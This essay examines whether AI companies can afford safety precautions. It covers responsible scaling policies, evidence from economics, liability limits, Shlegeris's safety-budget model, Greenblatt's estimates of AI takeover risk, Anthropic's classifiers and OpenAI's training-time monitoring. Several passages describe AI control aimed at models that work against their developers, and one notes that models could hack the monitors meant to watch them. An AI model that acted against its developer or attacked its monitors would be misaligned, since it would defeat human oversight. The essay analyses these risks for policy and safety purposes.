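The best example is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic first published in September 2023 to set out how it would assess and reduce potentially catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, and that some companies also built filters like its own to block bioweapons requests. The timing is consistent with the others following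 Anthropic's example but doesn't prove that they did. Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic did, which *Don’t rely on a race to the top* cites as evidence that the race isn't fast.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if the capability of its models far outstripped safety research, partly because its competitors had made no similar sacrifice, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argues that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, in which case a leading company's example would lower its rivals' safety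 standards as well as raise them.

Writing a safety policy costs an AI company very little, while stopping work on a new model could cost it billions. Rivals matched the leader's safety policy, but the leader itself gave up the measure of stopping work. Even a successful race to the top would have to reach every capable developer, so *Don't rely on a race to the top* calls for regulation to raise the minimum standard as well.

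### Employee satisfaction and share returns

The main AI start-ups are too young to show whether good conduct is profitable over decades, so the best evidence comes from ordinary companies. Jim Sinegal, chief executive of the American retailer Costco, said that rewarding shareholders in the long term requires pleasing customers and workers, while a stock analyst complained that Costco favoured its employees to the detriment of shareholders. Edmans (2011), in *Does the Stock Market Fully Value Intangibles?*, quoted both and tested which view holds for large American companies in general.

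Edmans calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the "100 Best Companies to Work For in America" the month after each list appeared, in proportion to their market value. From 1984 to 2009, this portfolio earned 3.5% a year more than expected, given movements in the whole market and the different returns of small companies, cheaply priced companies and companies whose shares had recently done well. Compared with other companies in the same industries, the excess was 2.1% a year, which over 25 years would leave an investor with over 50% more money.

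Share returns are better evidence than profits of whether contented staff help a company do well. Profitable companies can afford to be generous, so a link between profits and contented staff could run in either direction. But investors already know about past profits and have paid for them in the share price, so a company that is merely doing well should not go on to beat the market. The companies on the list did beat it, partly because their earnings repeatedly exceeded investors' expectations. Around the four earnings announcements each year, their shares gained 1.2% to 1.7% more than those of similar companies.

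Later studies have mostly supported the finding. *Employee Satisfaction and Long-Run Stock Returns, 1984–2020* (Boustanifar and Kang, 2022) gave each company equal weight and found an excess return of 2% to 2.7% a year, which did not shrink over time and was especially large in crises. *Employee satisfaction, labor market flexibility, and stock returns around the world* (Edmans, Pu and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 countries and found a stronger link where companies can hire and fire easily and workers can respond to good treatment by joining or staying. The market for AI researchers fits that description better than most labor markets do.

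The size of the gain is less certain. Celiker, Chowdhury and Sonaer (2021), in *Undervaluation of Employee Satisfaction*, found that between 1998 and 2017 the excess return came entirely from listed companies whose shares had done badly over the previous two years. Those companies beat expectations by 12.65% in the following year, and the rest by 1.11%, too little to rule out chance. Contented staff may still be valuable to a successful company, because an excess return appears only where investors have underestimated a company, and they seem to underestimate good employers whose shares have done badly. The 3.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to what any particular company would gain by treating its staff better.

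Edmans also acknowledged that employee satisfaction might not have caused the high returns, because the study was not a randomized experiment. Good managers may produce both satisfied employees and high returns. Employees who privately expect their company to prosper may also report being happier, though Edmans thought this unlikely to explain the result because the measured returns began seven months after the survey.

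### Social responsibility and company value

Evidence about how companies treat everyone else is more mixed. In *Socially Responsible Firms*, Ferrell, Liang and Renneboog (2016) tested a suspicion close to Friedman's, that executives who do good with company money are indulging themselves at shareholders' expense. If so, social responsibility should be most common at badly governed companies, where managers hold idle cash and are paid the same however the company performs.

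*Socially Responsible Firms* (Ferrell and Liang, 2017) summarizes research on thousands of the largest companies in many countries. Companies that hoarded less cash, paid out more to shareholders and tied managers' pay more closely to performance had higher ratings for social responsibility. Higher ratings also went with higher company value. This is good evidence against the idea that responsibility is usually a symptom of bad management, but weaker evidence that responsibility makes a company more valuable, because good management might account for both. Ferrell and Liang conclude only that social responsibility in general is "not inconsistent with shareholder wealth maximization".

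The most influential study in this field, published in 2014 by Robert Eccles, Ioannis Ioannou and George Serafeim, reported that "high sustainability" companies outperformed similar companies with weaker environmental and social policies between 1993 and 2010, in both share returns and accounting profits. King (2024) tried to repeat the analysis in *Do Sustainable Companies Have Better Financial Performance?* and could not. The original result depended on pairing each of 90 sustainable companies with a close match, and King calculated that the reported success in finding such matches was extremely improbable. King also tested 1,600 versions of the comparison, varying which companies counted as sustainable and how closely the pairs had to match, and found no reliable link between sustainability and financial performance.

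The original authors have issued two corrections, according to the investment magazine IPE. They had left out the word "not" before "significant" in one of their conclusions, and a coding error had inflated the difference in returns from 4.4% to 4.8%. King did not test the work of Edmans or of Ferrell and colleagues, who used different data.

Berchicci and King (2022), in *Building knowledge by mapping model uncertainty in six studies*, help explain why research on this question disagrees so much. They re-examined six important studies with conflicting results and found that all six fit one pattern. Companies that behave better tend to perform better financially, but companies that improve their conduct seldom see their finances improve afterwards. One would expect this if financial success funds good conduct, or if good management produces both. The pattern is discouraging for an AI company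 that hopes to profit by becoming more careful.

### Trade-offs after every profitable kindness

Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that trade-offs would still be everywhere even if good treatment did raise returns. In their example, a good employer could always raise wages further by cutting its dividend.

A correlation between good treatment and returns cannot refute this, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company can raise its annual pay bill in steps of $10 million. Through better retention, the first step saves it $15 million, the second another $11 million and the third another $7 million. A profit-maximising company takes the first two steps and gains $6 million. A researcher who compares it with a company that took neither will correctly find that the company that pays more is more profitable. Yet the third step would cost shareholders $3 million. Researchers can learn little about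 such steps from existing companies, because companies seldom take them.

Edmans cites a 1989 study by Abowd, which found that when companies announced pay increases, their market value fell by a dollar for every dollar of the increase. Investors evidently saw the increases as a transfer from themselves to the staff, although Edmans's own results suggest that investors underestimate the value of satisfied staff.

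The Business Roundtable has claimed that all stakeholders' interests are "inseparable in the long term". Bebchuk and Tallarita reply that if companies faced only choices in which everyone wins, maximising shareholder value would already be the best a company could do for everyone else, so there would be no need to promise stakeholders anything.

Their argument shows that trade-offs are common, but not that they are large. In the invented example, the third step gives employees $10 million and costs shareholders only $3 million. Just past the point where more generosity stops raising profit, its costs are only slightly larger than its savings, so a little more usually reduces profit only slightly. An AI company may likewise lose very little profit by testing a model for a few days longer than profit alone would justify.

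### Harm to strangers and disasters larger than the company

Good conduct pays least when it protects outsiders, who have no business with the company to withdraw and often cannot trace the harm to its source. Protecting them pays for itself only if regulators or publicity would make harming them expensive for the company.

Even if courts could trace every injury, a company cannot pay out more than it has. Imagine a company worth $2 trillion that runs a 1% risk of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, so society would gain from any precaution that removed the risk for less than that. But the shareholders can lose only the $2 trillion their shares are worth. Their expected loss is $20 billion, which is the most a company acting purely for them would spend to remove the risk.

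In general, if a disaster has probability *p* and causes damage *H* that exceeds the company's assets *A*, the company's expected liability is at most *p* × *A*. Victims bear the remaining *p* × (*H* − *A*), which is $180 billion in the example. Liability also gives the company no reason to make such a disaster smaller. A safeguard that reduced the damage from $40 trillion to $20 trillion would save the shareholders nothing, because they would lose everything either way.

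The fear of ruin is still a real incentive. An expected loss of $20 billion is more than Anthropic's operating costs for the third quarter, and would justify a great deal of testing. But the incentive is this strong only if the company's leaders believe the risk is as high as 1%, and they have strong reasons to prefer a lower estimate.

### Putting a price on the risk

Some people would make safety profitable by law instead of hoping that it already is. Nottingham describes one such proposal, which came from a conversation with a law student. The government would treat AI companies as ordinary profit maximisers and make them liable for harm to outsiders, and the companies would use some of their profits to insure against it. If society wanted more innovation than companies could then afford, the government would subsidise it.

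The alternative Nottingham describes is to treat AI companies as public-interest bodies and spare them expensive liability, on the grounds that they keep only part of the value they create for society. Nottingham objects that lenient liability is a hidden subsidy for taking risks, whereas the pricing proposal would put a figure on both the liability and the subsidy. Nottingham adds that a company with a public mission could cite that mission to avoid paying for harm.

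Nottingham doubts that AI companies maximise profit, because they depend on a few researchers who often care about other things. This weakens the proposal only slightly, since a charge on risk would also influence a company that cared only partly about profit. Nottingham raises a more serious worry about cost, asking whether small developers of general-purpose models could afford the premiums, and whether large ones would stop offering benefits such as Google's free access for students. The law student replied that Google offers free access because doing so is profitable, not out of altruism.

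The greatest difficulty is finding someone to sell the insurance. A reader who commented on Nottingham's essay pointed out that even the largest insurers avoid this market because they fear a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Insurers can pay claims when accidents happen to a few customers at a time, but a flaw in a popular AI model could harm thousands of businesses on the same day. Compulsory insurance would increase the amount available to victims, but insurers' assets are limited, so some disasters would still exceed it.

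Pricing should work best for frequent and fairly small harms, such as faulty code or leaked data, because insurers can learn from past claims what to charge. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, so a government would have to estimate that risk itself and charge companies in advance, or forbid the most dangerous conduct.

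## The view that the choice is a range of measures at different costs

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes must still choose among dozens of precautions. It can test a model for another week, run a second model to monitor the first, turn away a lucrative customer, or decline to build the next system at all. One of these might cost a few thousand dollars and another several billion. People who hold the third main view want to know how much protection each measure gives and what it costs, and they think it is a mistake to treat all the measures as a single choice between profit and welfare. They expect that a company willing to give up a little profit can do a lot for other people.

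### Leaders who accept slightly lower profits

Barnett (2024) argued in *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces* that AI developers' own values would play "a relatively minor role" compared with customers' wishes and regulators' demands. In another discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people debate how to do the most good, a reader replied to Barnett that leaders can act on their values even when it costs them some profit. Elon Musk changed the rules on hate speech at X, formerly Twitter, presumably because of his own views. X seems to have lost users and advertisers, but it is still popular.

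The reader thought that AI companies had similar freedom. A company could, for example, train its model to object more often to animal cruelty and probably not lose much business. It would lose even less if it made its money from a model that traded shares.

X is an imperfect example because Musk had bought the whole company and had no public shareholders to satisfy. Leaders who put their values ahead of profit also do not always make other people better off. The reader also mentioned companies that promised to buy only cage-free eggs, but those promises followed campaigns for the change, so they are better evidence of what campaigners can achieve. Still, X shows that a large company can make an unprofitable decision and stay in business, and the reply to Barnett depends on little more than that.

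The reader added that it is often hard to tell how much a decision affects profit. A policy that cost Anthropic half a percent of its third-quarter revenue would have taken $85 million, but nobody could have detected that loss in a quarter when revenue grew by about 45%. Aspen Publishing's *Supplemental Materials Part 4 Chapter 14*, written for law students, argues that even shareholders who cared only about money would give managers some freedom to sacrifice profit, because policing every decision would cost more than it saved. Small sacrifices are therefore both cheap and hard to prevent. But that freedom also covers managers who waste money on themselves, and a manager who dislikes a safeguard can use the uncertainty to exaggerate its cost.

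### Why a small step away from maximum profit costs little

A company's profit depends partly on how many days it tests a new model. If it tests too little, accidents drive customers away, and if it tests too long, rivals win them first. Profit is highest somewhere in between. Around that point, an extra day of testing goes from adding a little profit to taking a little away, so a company that tests slightly longer than profit alone would justify loses almost nothing. But the people the testing protects gain about as much from the extra day as they did from the day before.

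Let *d* be the size of a small step away from the most profitable choice. The profit curve is flat at its peak, so the lost profit is roughly *k* × *d*², where *k* is larger the more sharply the curve bends there. The benefit to other people does not peak at that point, so it is roughly *b* × *d*, where *b* is the benefit per unit of step. Halving the step therefore halves the benefit but divides the loss by four.

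In an invented example, a company's profit peaks at 110. A step of *d* away from that peak lowers profit by 10*d*² and gives other people a benefit of 8*d*, in the same units.

| Step (*d*) | Profit lost | Profit left | Benefit to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 109.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 108.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 103.6 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 8 |

The smallest step gives other people eight times what it costs the shareholders. At 0.8, other people gain as much as the shareholders lose, and at 1 they gain less. If the company's leaders valued other people's gains as highly as the shareholders' money, they would stop at 0.4, where the total for everyone is greatest, and give up about 1.5% of profit. Leaders who valued those gains only a quarter as highly would stop at 0.1, which provides a quarter of the benefit of 0.4 at a sixteenth of the cost.

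In 1985 the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen used similar reasoning to explain why firms often leave their prices alone when conditions change. A firm with a slightly outdated price loses very little, though many such firms together can affect the whole economy.

This is consistent with Bebchuk and Tallarita, since shareholders lose something in every row of the table. The disagreement is about how much they lose. Someone will expect a lot from well-meaning leaders if they think most of the useful steps look like the top row, and very little if they think most look like the bottom row.

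The argument assumes that the company already spends something on the protective measure for its own benefit, as it does on testing or pay. But many safeguards for outsiders earn the company nothing, so the most profitable amount to spend on them is zero, and even the first dollar spent reduces profit by a full dollar. The extreme case is preventing human extinction, which the AI researcher David Krueger calls a common good in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Spending on such a safeguard may still be well worth it for society.

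The 1989 study of pay increases that Edmans cites also poses a problem for the argument, because a modest pay rise should hardly affect a company's market value if the company is at the top of a smooth curve. Either investors misjudged the increases or the top of the curve is less flat than the theory assumes.

### Techniques and the safety budget

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, applies the idea of a range of measures to AI companies in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026). In this model, a developer can make its AI safer only by making it less useful, and its "safety budget" is the most usefulness it will give up. Companies can give up money, speed or features. One could measure usefulness, for example, by how fast the developer progresses towards its goals compared with a developer that ignored the risk, so a burdensome precaution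 might be equivalent to a 20% slowdown.

People who want more safety can then either invent techniques that provide more safety for each unit of usefulness given up, or persuade the developer to give up more usefulness so that it adopts more of the existing techniques.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of causing a serious accident, and the developer could take any of four precautions.

| Precaution | Usefulness given up | Accident risk removed |
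|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitoring for misuse | 1% | 4 points |
| A second team of testers | 2% | 3 points |
| Human approval of risky actions | 7% | 5 points |
| Holding the model back for six months | 40% | 7 points |

A developer with a budget of 3% buys the monitoring and the testers, which leaves a risk of 13%. If its staff persuade it to spend 10%, it adds human approval and the risk falls to 8%. If researchers instead reduce the cost of human approval from 7% to 2%, the developer could keep its budget of 3%, replace the testers with human approval, and lower the risk to 11%.

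Whether anyone should want a larger safety budget depends on why the developer is holding back. Shlegeris describes a "rushed reasonable developer", which understands the risks and shares the safety advocates' values but is in a hurry for a good reason. For instance, it may think it would be disastrous if a competitor a year behind caught up. Better techniques help such a developer, and better evidence about which risks are real lets it spend its budget on those. Making the developer more capable may also help, because a developer with a comfortable lead gains less from extra speed. Shlegeris thinks this effect is weak in practice, since advances leak to rivals through products, new hires, conversations at parties and hacking. A developer that already weighs the dangers of delay against the dangers of haste correctly doesn't need a larger safety budget, and outsiders who forced one on it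 would make matters worse.

Under what Shlegeris calls "limited political will", the developer cares much less about the risk than safety advocates do, but the advocates have some influence over the developer, perhaps because they work there and can threaten to resign. In the simplest case, the company agrees to concessions up to a fixed total cost and lets the advocates choose them. The advocates will pick the measures that give the most safety for that cost, and as employees they can check that the company carries them out. The size of the budget depends on their bargaining power, and they can enlarge it by recruiting valuable colleagues to their side or by finding evidence that changes the leaders' minds.

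The two kinds of developer may adopt the same precautions for years, so an outsider can't easily tell them apart. If their rivals stopped and there was no longer a reason to hurry, a reasonable developer would slow down voluntarily, while a reluctant one would need as much pressure as before.

### When a company acts to satisfy outsiders

Shlegeris thinks the model fails when the pressure comes from people whose beliefs about safety differ from those of the person using the model. A company facing complaints from poorly informed staff will look for the cheapest way to calm them. Outside risk assessors must give reasons their own audience finds sensible, so the company will work on whatever the assessors can explain. Legislators have to name precautions in advance and choose ones an inspector can verify, while companies lobby over the wording. In each case, whether the company adopts a precaution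 may depend only loosely on how much it reduces risk.

Talking about enlarging the safety budget then makes little sense, because more pressure may only produce more safety theatre. The outside auditors that six companies agreed to hire under the White House accord could have this effect if the companies learn to prepare for audits instead of accidents.

A legal limit on total risk would avoid the problem, since a company would have to look for the cheapest precautions that really brought its risk below the limit. Shlegeris does not expect such a limit, because he thinks companies will be running perhaps a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover each year, and that a government which believed this would do something far more drastic. If a rule did require a company to show that its risk was below some threshold, he would expect the company's estimate to be wrong. There is less reason for this pessimism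 about smaller and more frequent harms, because regulators can count leaked records or fraudulent transactions and compare the count with the company's prediction.

In such cases Shlegeris would rank precautions by how hard it is to get a company to adopt them. That depends on the cost to the company, how easy the request is to understand, who happens to like it, and whether anyone can check that the company has complied. He also favours techniques that work even at a company reluctant to take precautions. This is one reason he is interested in AI control, which tries to keep a model from doing damage even if it is working against its developer. Outsiders can test such defences more easily than they can test whether a model has good intentions.

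### Concentrating the expense on dangerous actions

If a precaution is too expensive to apply everywhere, a company may be able to apply it only where it matters. Researchers call the extra cost or lost performance from making a system safe a "safety tax" or "alignment tax". The usual objection to an expensive precaution is that rivals who skip it can charge lower prices. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Gooen (2026) replies that this objection assumes a company incurs the tax on everything its AI does.

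If one action in a thousand could lead to a catastrophe, and handling that action safely costs a hundred times as much as usual, the total cost rises by roughly 10% (0.999 + 0.001 × 100 ≈ 1.1). Just as a business gives a few trusted employees direct access to its bank account and makes everyone else submit a request, companies could reserve slow, heavily checked AI agents for tasks such as developing the next frontier model.

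If the share of dangerous actions were 1% instead of 0.1%, total costs would almost double. Gooen accepts that the plan fails if the risk is spread thinly over many tasks, but doesn't expect it to be. A company also has to recognise a dangerous action before the AI takes it, which is easier for a bank transfer than for a few lines of code that turn out to matter a year later.

How much ability a model loses when a precaution is added may also depend on how the model represents information. A language model represents information as long lists of numbers, which one can picture as positions in a space with very many dimensions. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, assumes that making a model safer means moving in one direction in that space, and that the model's abilities depend on a particular set of directions. The tax rate is the square of the cosine of the angle between the safety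 direction and that set. At 90 degrees the rate is zero, and the model becomes safer without losing any ability. At 60 degrees it is 25%, and at zero degrees it is 100%. The theory allows for a rate of zero, but only measurements on real models can establish how common that is.

### Decisions that have no small version

Departing slightly from the most profitable choice costs a company little, but some decisions don't allow a slight departure. A company can test for one more day or raise pay by 1%, whereas it either signs a contract or doesn't.

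A company can choose how widely to release a model and with which features. It can give the model to a few hundred testers, sell access through its own servers, or publish the files for anyone to download. It can also leave out the riskiest features. But once other people have copied the files, the company cannot get them back.

In the table of four precautions, a safety budget of 10% covers everything except the six-month delay, which is all-or-nothing. Raising the budget to 40% would make the model no safer, because the developer could afford the delay only by giving up the three cheaper precautions, which together remove more risk. For a decision this large, a leader who is somewhat more willing to sacrifice profit may make the same choice as one who isn't. Shlegeris counts refusing to train or deploy a model whose risks the company can't control as an expensive item in the same budget.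 Refusing does belong in the budget, but a company that spends years steadily adopting cheaper precautions may be no closer to doing it.

Leaving the race is the largest of these decisions, and Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, does not believe it would achieve much. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview from July 2025, he predicts that rivals would welcome Anthropic's departure because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily. He thinks that if everyone who shared his worries left the field, progress would slow only slightly. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in the company through his wife, one of its co-founders, and acknowledges that nobody can regard him as independent. His argument concerns leaving altogether and is much less persuasive against a pause of a few months by a company that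 stays in business.

### Races and small costs that add up

The result of the worked example depends on how sharply profit falls away from its peak. If competition were so fierce that a step of *d* cost shareholders 1,000*d*² instead of 10*d*², a step of 0.1 would cost them 10 and still give other people only 0.8. Only steps smaller than 0.008 would give other people more than they cost shareholders.

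A close race can have this effect, because a company that finishes a week behind may lose most of the customers. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which models companies competing to build powerful AI, finds that they spend less on safety when they are evenly matched than when one has an overwhelming advantage. This fits the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which a leader could be only as cautious as its lead allowed. Competition between AI companies probably falls between the two versions of the example. Customers move when a rival has the better model, as Anthropic seems to have found in the summer of 2026, but they don't all move in the same week.

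Sharp peaks affect some precautions much more than others. Delaying a release shortens the company's lead, whereas improving the procedure for reporting dangerous behaviour hardly affects it. So even a company in a close race can take some precautions without losing much of its lead, though they may not be the ones that matter most.

Cheap measures can also become expensive in combination. If ten of them affect unrelated parts of the business, and each is a step of 0.1 in the original example, the company gives up 1 in total and other people gain 8. But if all ten delay the same product, they add up to a single step of 1, which costs the company 10, while other people still gain 8. The first measure then costs 0.1 and the tenth costs 1.9, so a manager who approves each one separately, assuming it costs only 0.1, will underestimate the total cost by a factor of ten.

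The same is true of computing costs. The AI safety researcher Charbel Raphael estimates that having a smaller model monitor a larger one would add about 10% to the cost of everyday use, though he has not run the experiment. Five safeguards that each added 10% to the running total would together raise it by 61%. Staff who propose the fifth may meet more resistance than those who proposed the first, even if the fifth is better.

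### Cheap measures in place of expensive ones

A company that has adopted every inexpensive precaution may still be running an unacceptable risk. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt sets out five levels of effort to prevent AI takeover, which depend on how much support the work has, and guesses how much risk might remain at each. Charbel Raphael put the guesses into a table, the main part of which is shown below.

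| Plan | Support for safety | Chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation and about 10 years for safety work | 7% |
| B | The US government secures 1 to 3 years | 13% |
| C | The leading company spends its lead of 2 to 9 months on safety | 20% |
| D | A small team inside the company, with limited computing power | 45% |
| E | Less support than in Plan D | 75% |

If the guesses are right, the small team reduces the risk by 30 percentage points, more than any later step. This fits the view that cheap measures can help a lot. But a 45% chance of AI takeover remains, which a company could cut to 20% by using its whole lead for safety. Greenblatt also thinks Plan D is the most likely of the five, and it accounts for more than half of the total risk in Charbel Raphael's table. The risk estimates are one researcher's guesses, and companies that support a safety team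 may also be more careful in other ways, so the team may not account for the whole difference.

Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, sees an even larger gap. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports his view that companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors or asteroids, and that they won't do so without regulation. If he is right, a precaution that halves the risk at no cost would help, but the system would still be far from safe enough.

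Cheap measures do harm if they replace expensive ones, especially when the cheap measures are easy to advertise and do little. When a legislator proposes a compulsory delay, a company can point to its monitoring and testers, and the legislator may accept them as sufficient. Bebchuk and Tallarita made a similar complaint about promises to stakeholders.

Better safety techniques can also encourage companies to take more risks. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* describes a hypothetical breakthrough, known to every developer, that makes many AI systems safe with little loss of performance. Developers might use it to build more powerful systems sooner, much as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* predicts a stronger effect when companies are well short of the performance they could achieve. That makes sense, because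 a company that has been holding back for safety reasons can respond to a breakthrough by releasing what it held back, while one already developing as fast as it can has less room to speed up. Techniques that sacrifice little performance may therefore reduce risk most at the most reckless companies, if those companies adopt them.

Safety measures that are cheap today may become expensive or stop working as AI systems become more capable. *Safety tax functions* argues that the cost of safety varies with capability and will probably peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. A comment on Shlegeris's essay raises the more immediate worry that models are getting better at hacking and could attack the monitors themselves, which would remove much of the benefit of inexpensive control techniques.

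A company with a limited budget should therefore think about when to spend it. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which considers a leading company willing to slow down for several months, suggests accepting some risk of losing control at earlier stages to leave more time for making the eventual handover of work to AI safe. A company that followed this advice would look careless at first, and outsiders would have to trust that it meant to slow down later, when stopping would cost far more.

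### Companies that do not adopt even the cheap measures

A company may neglect safety measures because it doesn't take a risk seriously, rather than because of their cost. In *Ten people on the inside*, an essay from January 2025, Shlegeris imagined a company that talks about AI risk but does not take seriously the possibility that its own models will work against it. Ten employees do take it seriously, but they have perhaps 3% of the company's computing power and very little influence, and they can continue only while letting them work is easier for the company than firing them. Any measure they introduce must be cheap and stay out of everyone else's way, or their colleagues will remove it. Shlegeris thought that ten thoughtful people could still reduce the risk substantially, and that if several companies were building powerful AI at once, at least some would very likely be this careless.

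Several readers thought he was too optimistic. One objected that almost every useful precaution affects other people's work, because even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting it. A partial exception, this reader said, was monitoring the company's own use of its models after the event, which would disturb only a few people. The same reader doubted the 3% and suggested 0.3%, since the company would regard the team's work as less valuable than other research. Another reader pointed out that managers might come to see people who worry about such risks as troublemakers and stop hiring them.

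These objections weaken the idea that a company is likely to take a precaution if it costs little. A monitor that uses 1% of a company's computing power may still require an engineer to change a system that works, and the engineer gets no reward for the change but all the blame if something breaks. The change can therefore be trivial for the company but risky for the person who has to approve it. A company may also limit precautions directly, for instance by capping the revenue that a protective team may cost it. Once the team reaches the cap, it can't add even a measure that would prevent a lot of harm for little lost revenue.

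Karnofsky is more hopeful that measures that burden companies little will spread. He told 80,000 Hours that a company can get very large benefits from a very small safety tax if it chooses well, and that a frontier company can develop precautions that are easy enough for its rivals to copy. But he sees no way to reach a really low level of risk without government policy and rules that bind everyone, partly because many developers do not believe in the dangers and do not want to slow down. Such a developer might copy a safeguard that had no drawbacks for it, but it would not accept a six-month delay just because the harm to its business had fallen from enormous to large.

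In his 2026 essay, Shlegeris also puts more weight on pushing companies to make larger sacrifices, and less on the ten people on the inside, than he did a year earlier. He still thinks a few people applying cheap techniques inside AI companies could be an important source of safety, and that researchers should consider how expensive and inconvenient their proposals are. But he worries that taking the companies' point of view for so long has made him think too much about what people with little influence can do.

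## What AI companies have and have not given up for safety

AI companies seldom publish what a precaution costs them, and when they do, it is often because they have found a way to reduce that cost. Outsiders have to estimate the cost of larger sacrifices, such as delaying a model or losing a customer, from contracts, dates and sales figures.

### Blocking dangerous requests

Anthropic uses classifiers, AI systems that check conversations with Claude and block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests. The newer version adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests.

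A company that spends $10 billion a year on running its models would spend about $2.4 billion on the first version of the classifiers and $100 million on the successor. Out of a million harmless requests, the first version would wrongly refuse 3,800 and the successor 500. The 0.38% figure is uncertain because it represents only 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the increase as not statistically significant.

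The successor gets most of its savings by screening every exchange with a simple check that reuses calculations Claude has already made, and sending only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier. Gooen's proposal would similarly concentrate the safety tax on the few actions that need it. An intermediate design that ran a better classifier on every exchange had raised computing costs by 50%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the new system, compares four designs, and the cheapest to run was also the best at resisting misuse.

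Anthropic pays for the classifiers' computing unless it can pass the cost on to customers, and some customers with innocent questions are wrongly refused. The main beneficiaries are strangers who will never know that the classifiers protected them. Anthropic also benefits because it can point to the classifiers when regulators or nervous business customers ask about misuse. At a cost of 1%, the classifiers are good evidence that a company will protect outsiders when doing so costs little, but they don't show what it would do if the cost were 20%.

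### Monitoring models during training

OpenAI monitors its own models, and in its statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), it estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored. That is twice the 10% that Charbel Raphael guessed for having a small model monitor a larger one.

OpenAI's monitoring costs more than Anthropic's classifiers because it examines more. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which review the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down. The system alerts the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

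The 20% applies to only some of OpenAI's work. The company requires monitoring when its more capable models use tools during tests or reinforcement learning, which is training in which a model learns from rewards. Since 7 August, it has also required monitoring whenever Astra, then its most advanced upcoming model, uses tools. If such work took up a quarter of OpenAI's computing, monitoring would add 5% to the total.

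OpenAI bears this cost itself, through more expensive research. It also has a selfish reason to pay, because a model that breaks into other people's systems exposes its developer to lawsuits and can damage the developer's own systems. The interests of outsiders and shareholders overlap more here than for weapons requests.

### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing

AI companies say little about the share of their staff or computing power that goes to safety research. The best-known figure comes from a promise OpenAI made in July 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said that over four years it would give this work 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

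The promise was less generous than it sounded because the amount of computing power was fixed. If OpenAI's total later increased tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it. Even so, OpenAI seems not to have kept the promise. Leike resigned in May 2024, complaining that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and OpenAI disbanded the team. According to press reports at the time, which relied on unnamed sources, OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

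Cost may not be the whole explanation. Sutskever had been on the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, so the team had lost much of its influence for reasons unrelated to chip prices. Breaking the promise also brought OpenAI much bad publicity, so a company that cared only about profit would probably have promised less or kept its word.

Computing may still be one of the easier things for an AI company to give up. Researchers can run many experiments at once, so losing 5% of their machines slows them by less than 5%, whereas a safety review that delays a release by two weeks also delays everything that depends on that release. Shlegeris's ten people on the inside could therefore do a lot of good with a small share of the computing. Sceptics reply that a safety team is mainly good publicity if it never delays a release, and that the Superalignment team lost out because it had been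 promised enough computing to interfere with the company's other work. Shlegeris is considering how much good the research does, while the sceptics are considering what its funding reveals about the company.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

A company that holds back a finished model loses sales as well as research time. In 2026 Anthropic initially restricted access to Claude Mythos, its most capable model for finding and exploiting software weaknesses, then released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

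Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much revenue the restriction cost. It cannot have severely damaged the business, since Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, and it may have cost little. In the third quarter Anthropic was renting $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, which suggests that it had more customers than it could easily serve. A company in that position can use the computing freed by the restriction to sell its other models.

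Anthropic also had business reasons for caution. If criminals had used Mythos to attack banks or hospitals, the company would have faced lawsuits and probably new regulation. Announcing that a model is too dangerous for general sale also advertises its abilities. Anthropic did turn away paying customers for the sake of public safety, but because the restriction also served its business, the case shows little about how much it would sacrifice.

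### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI delayed some of its training after its models were involved in a cyberattack in July on Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts other developers' AI models. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it tightened security, and stopped some of its research systems from running code or using the internet. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced these measures on 18 August.

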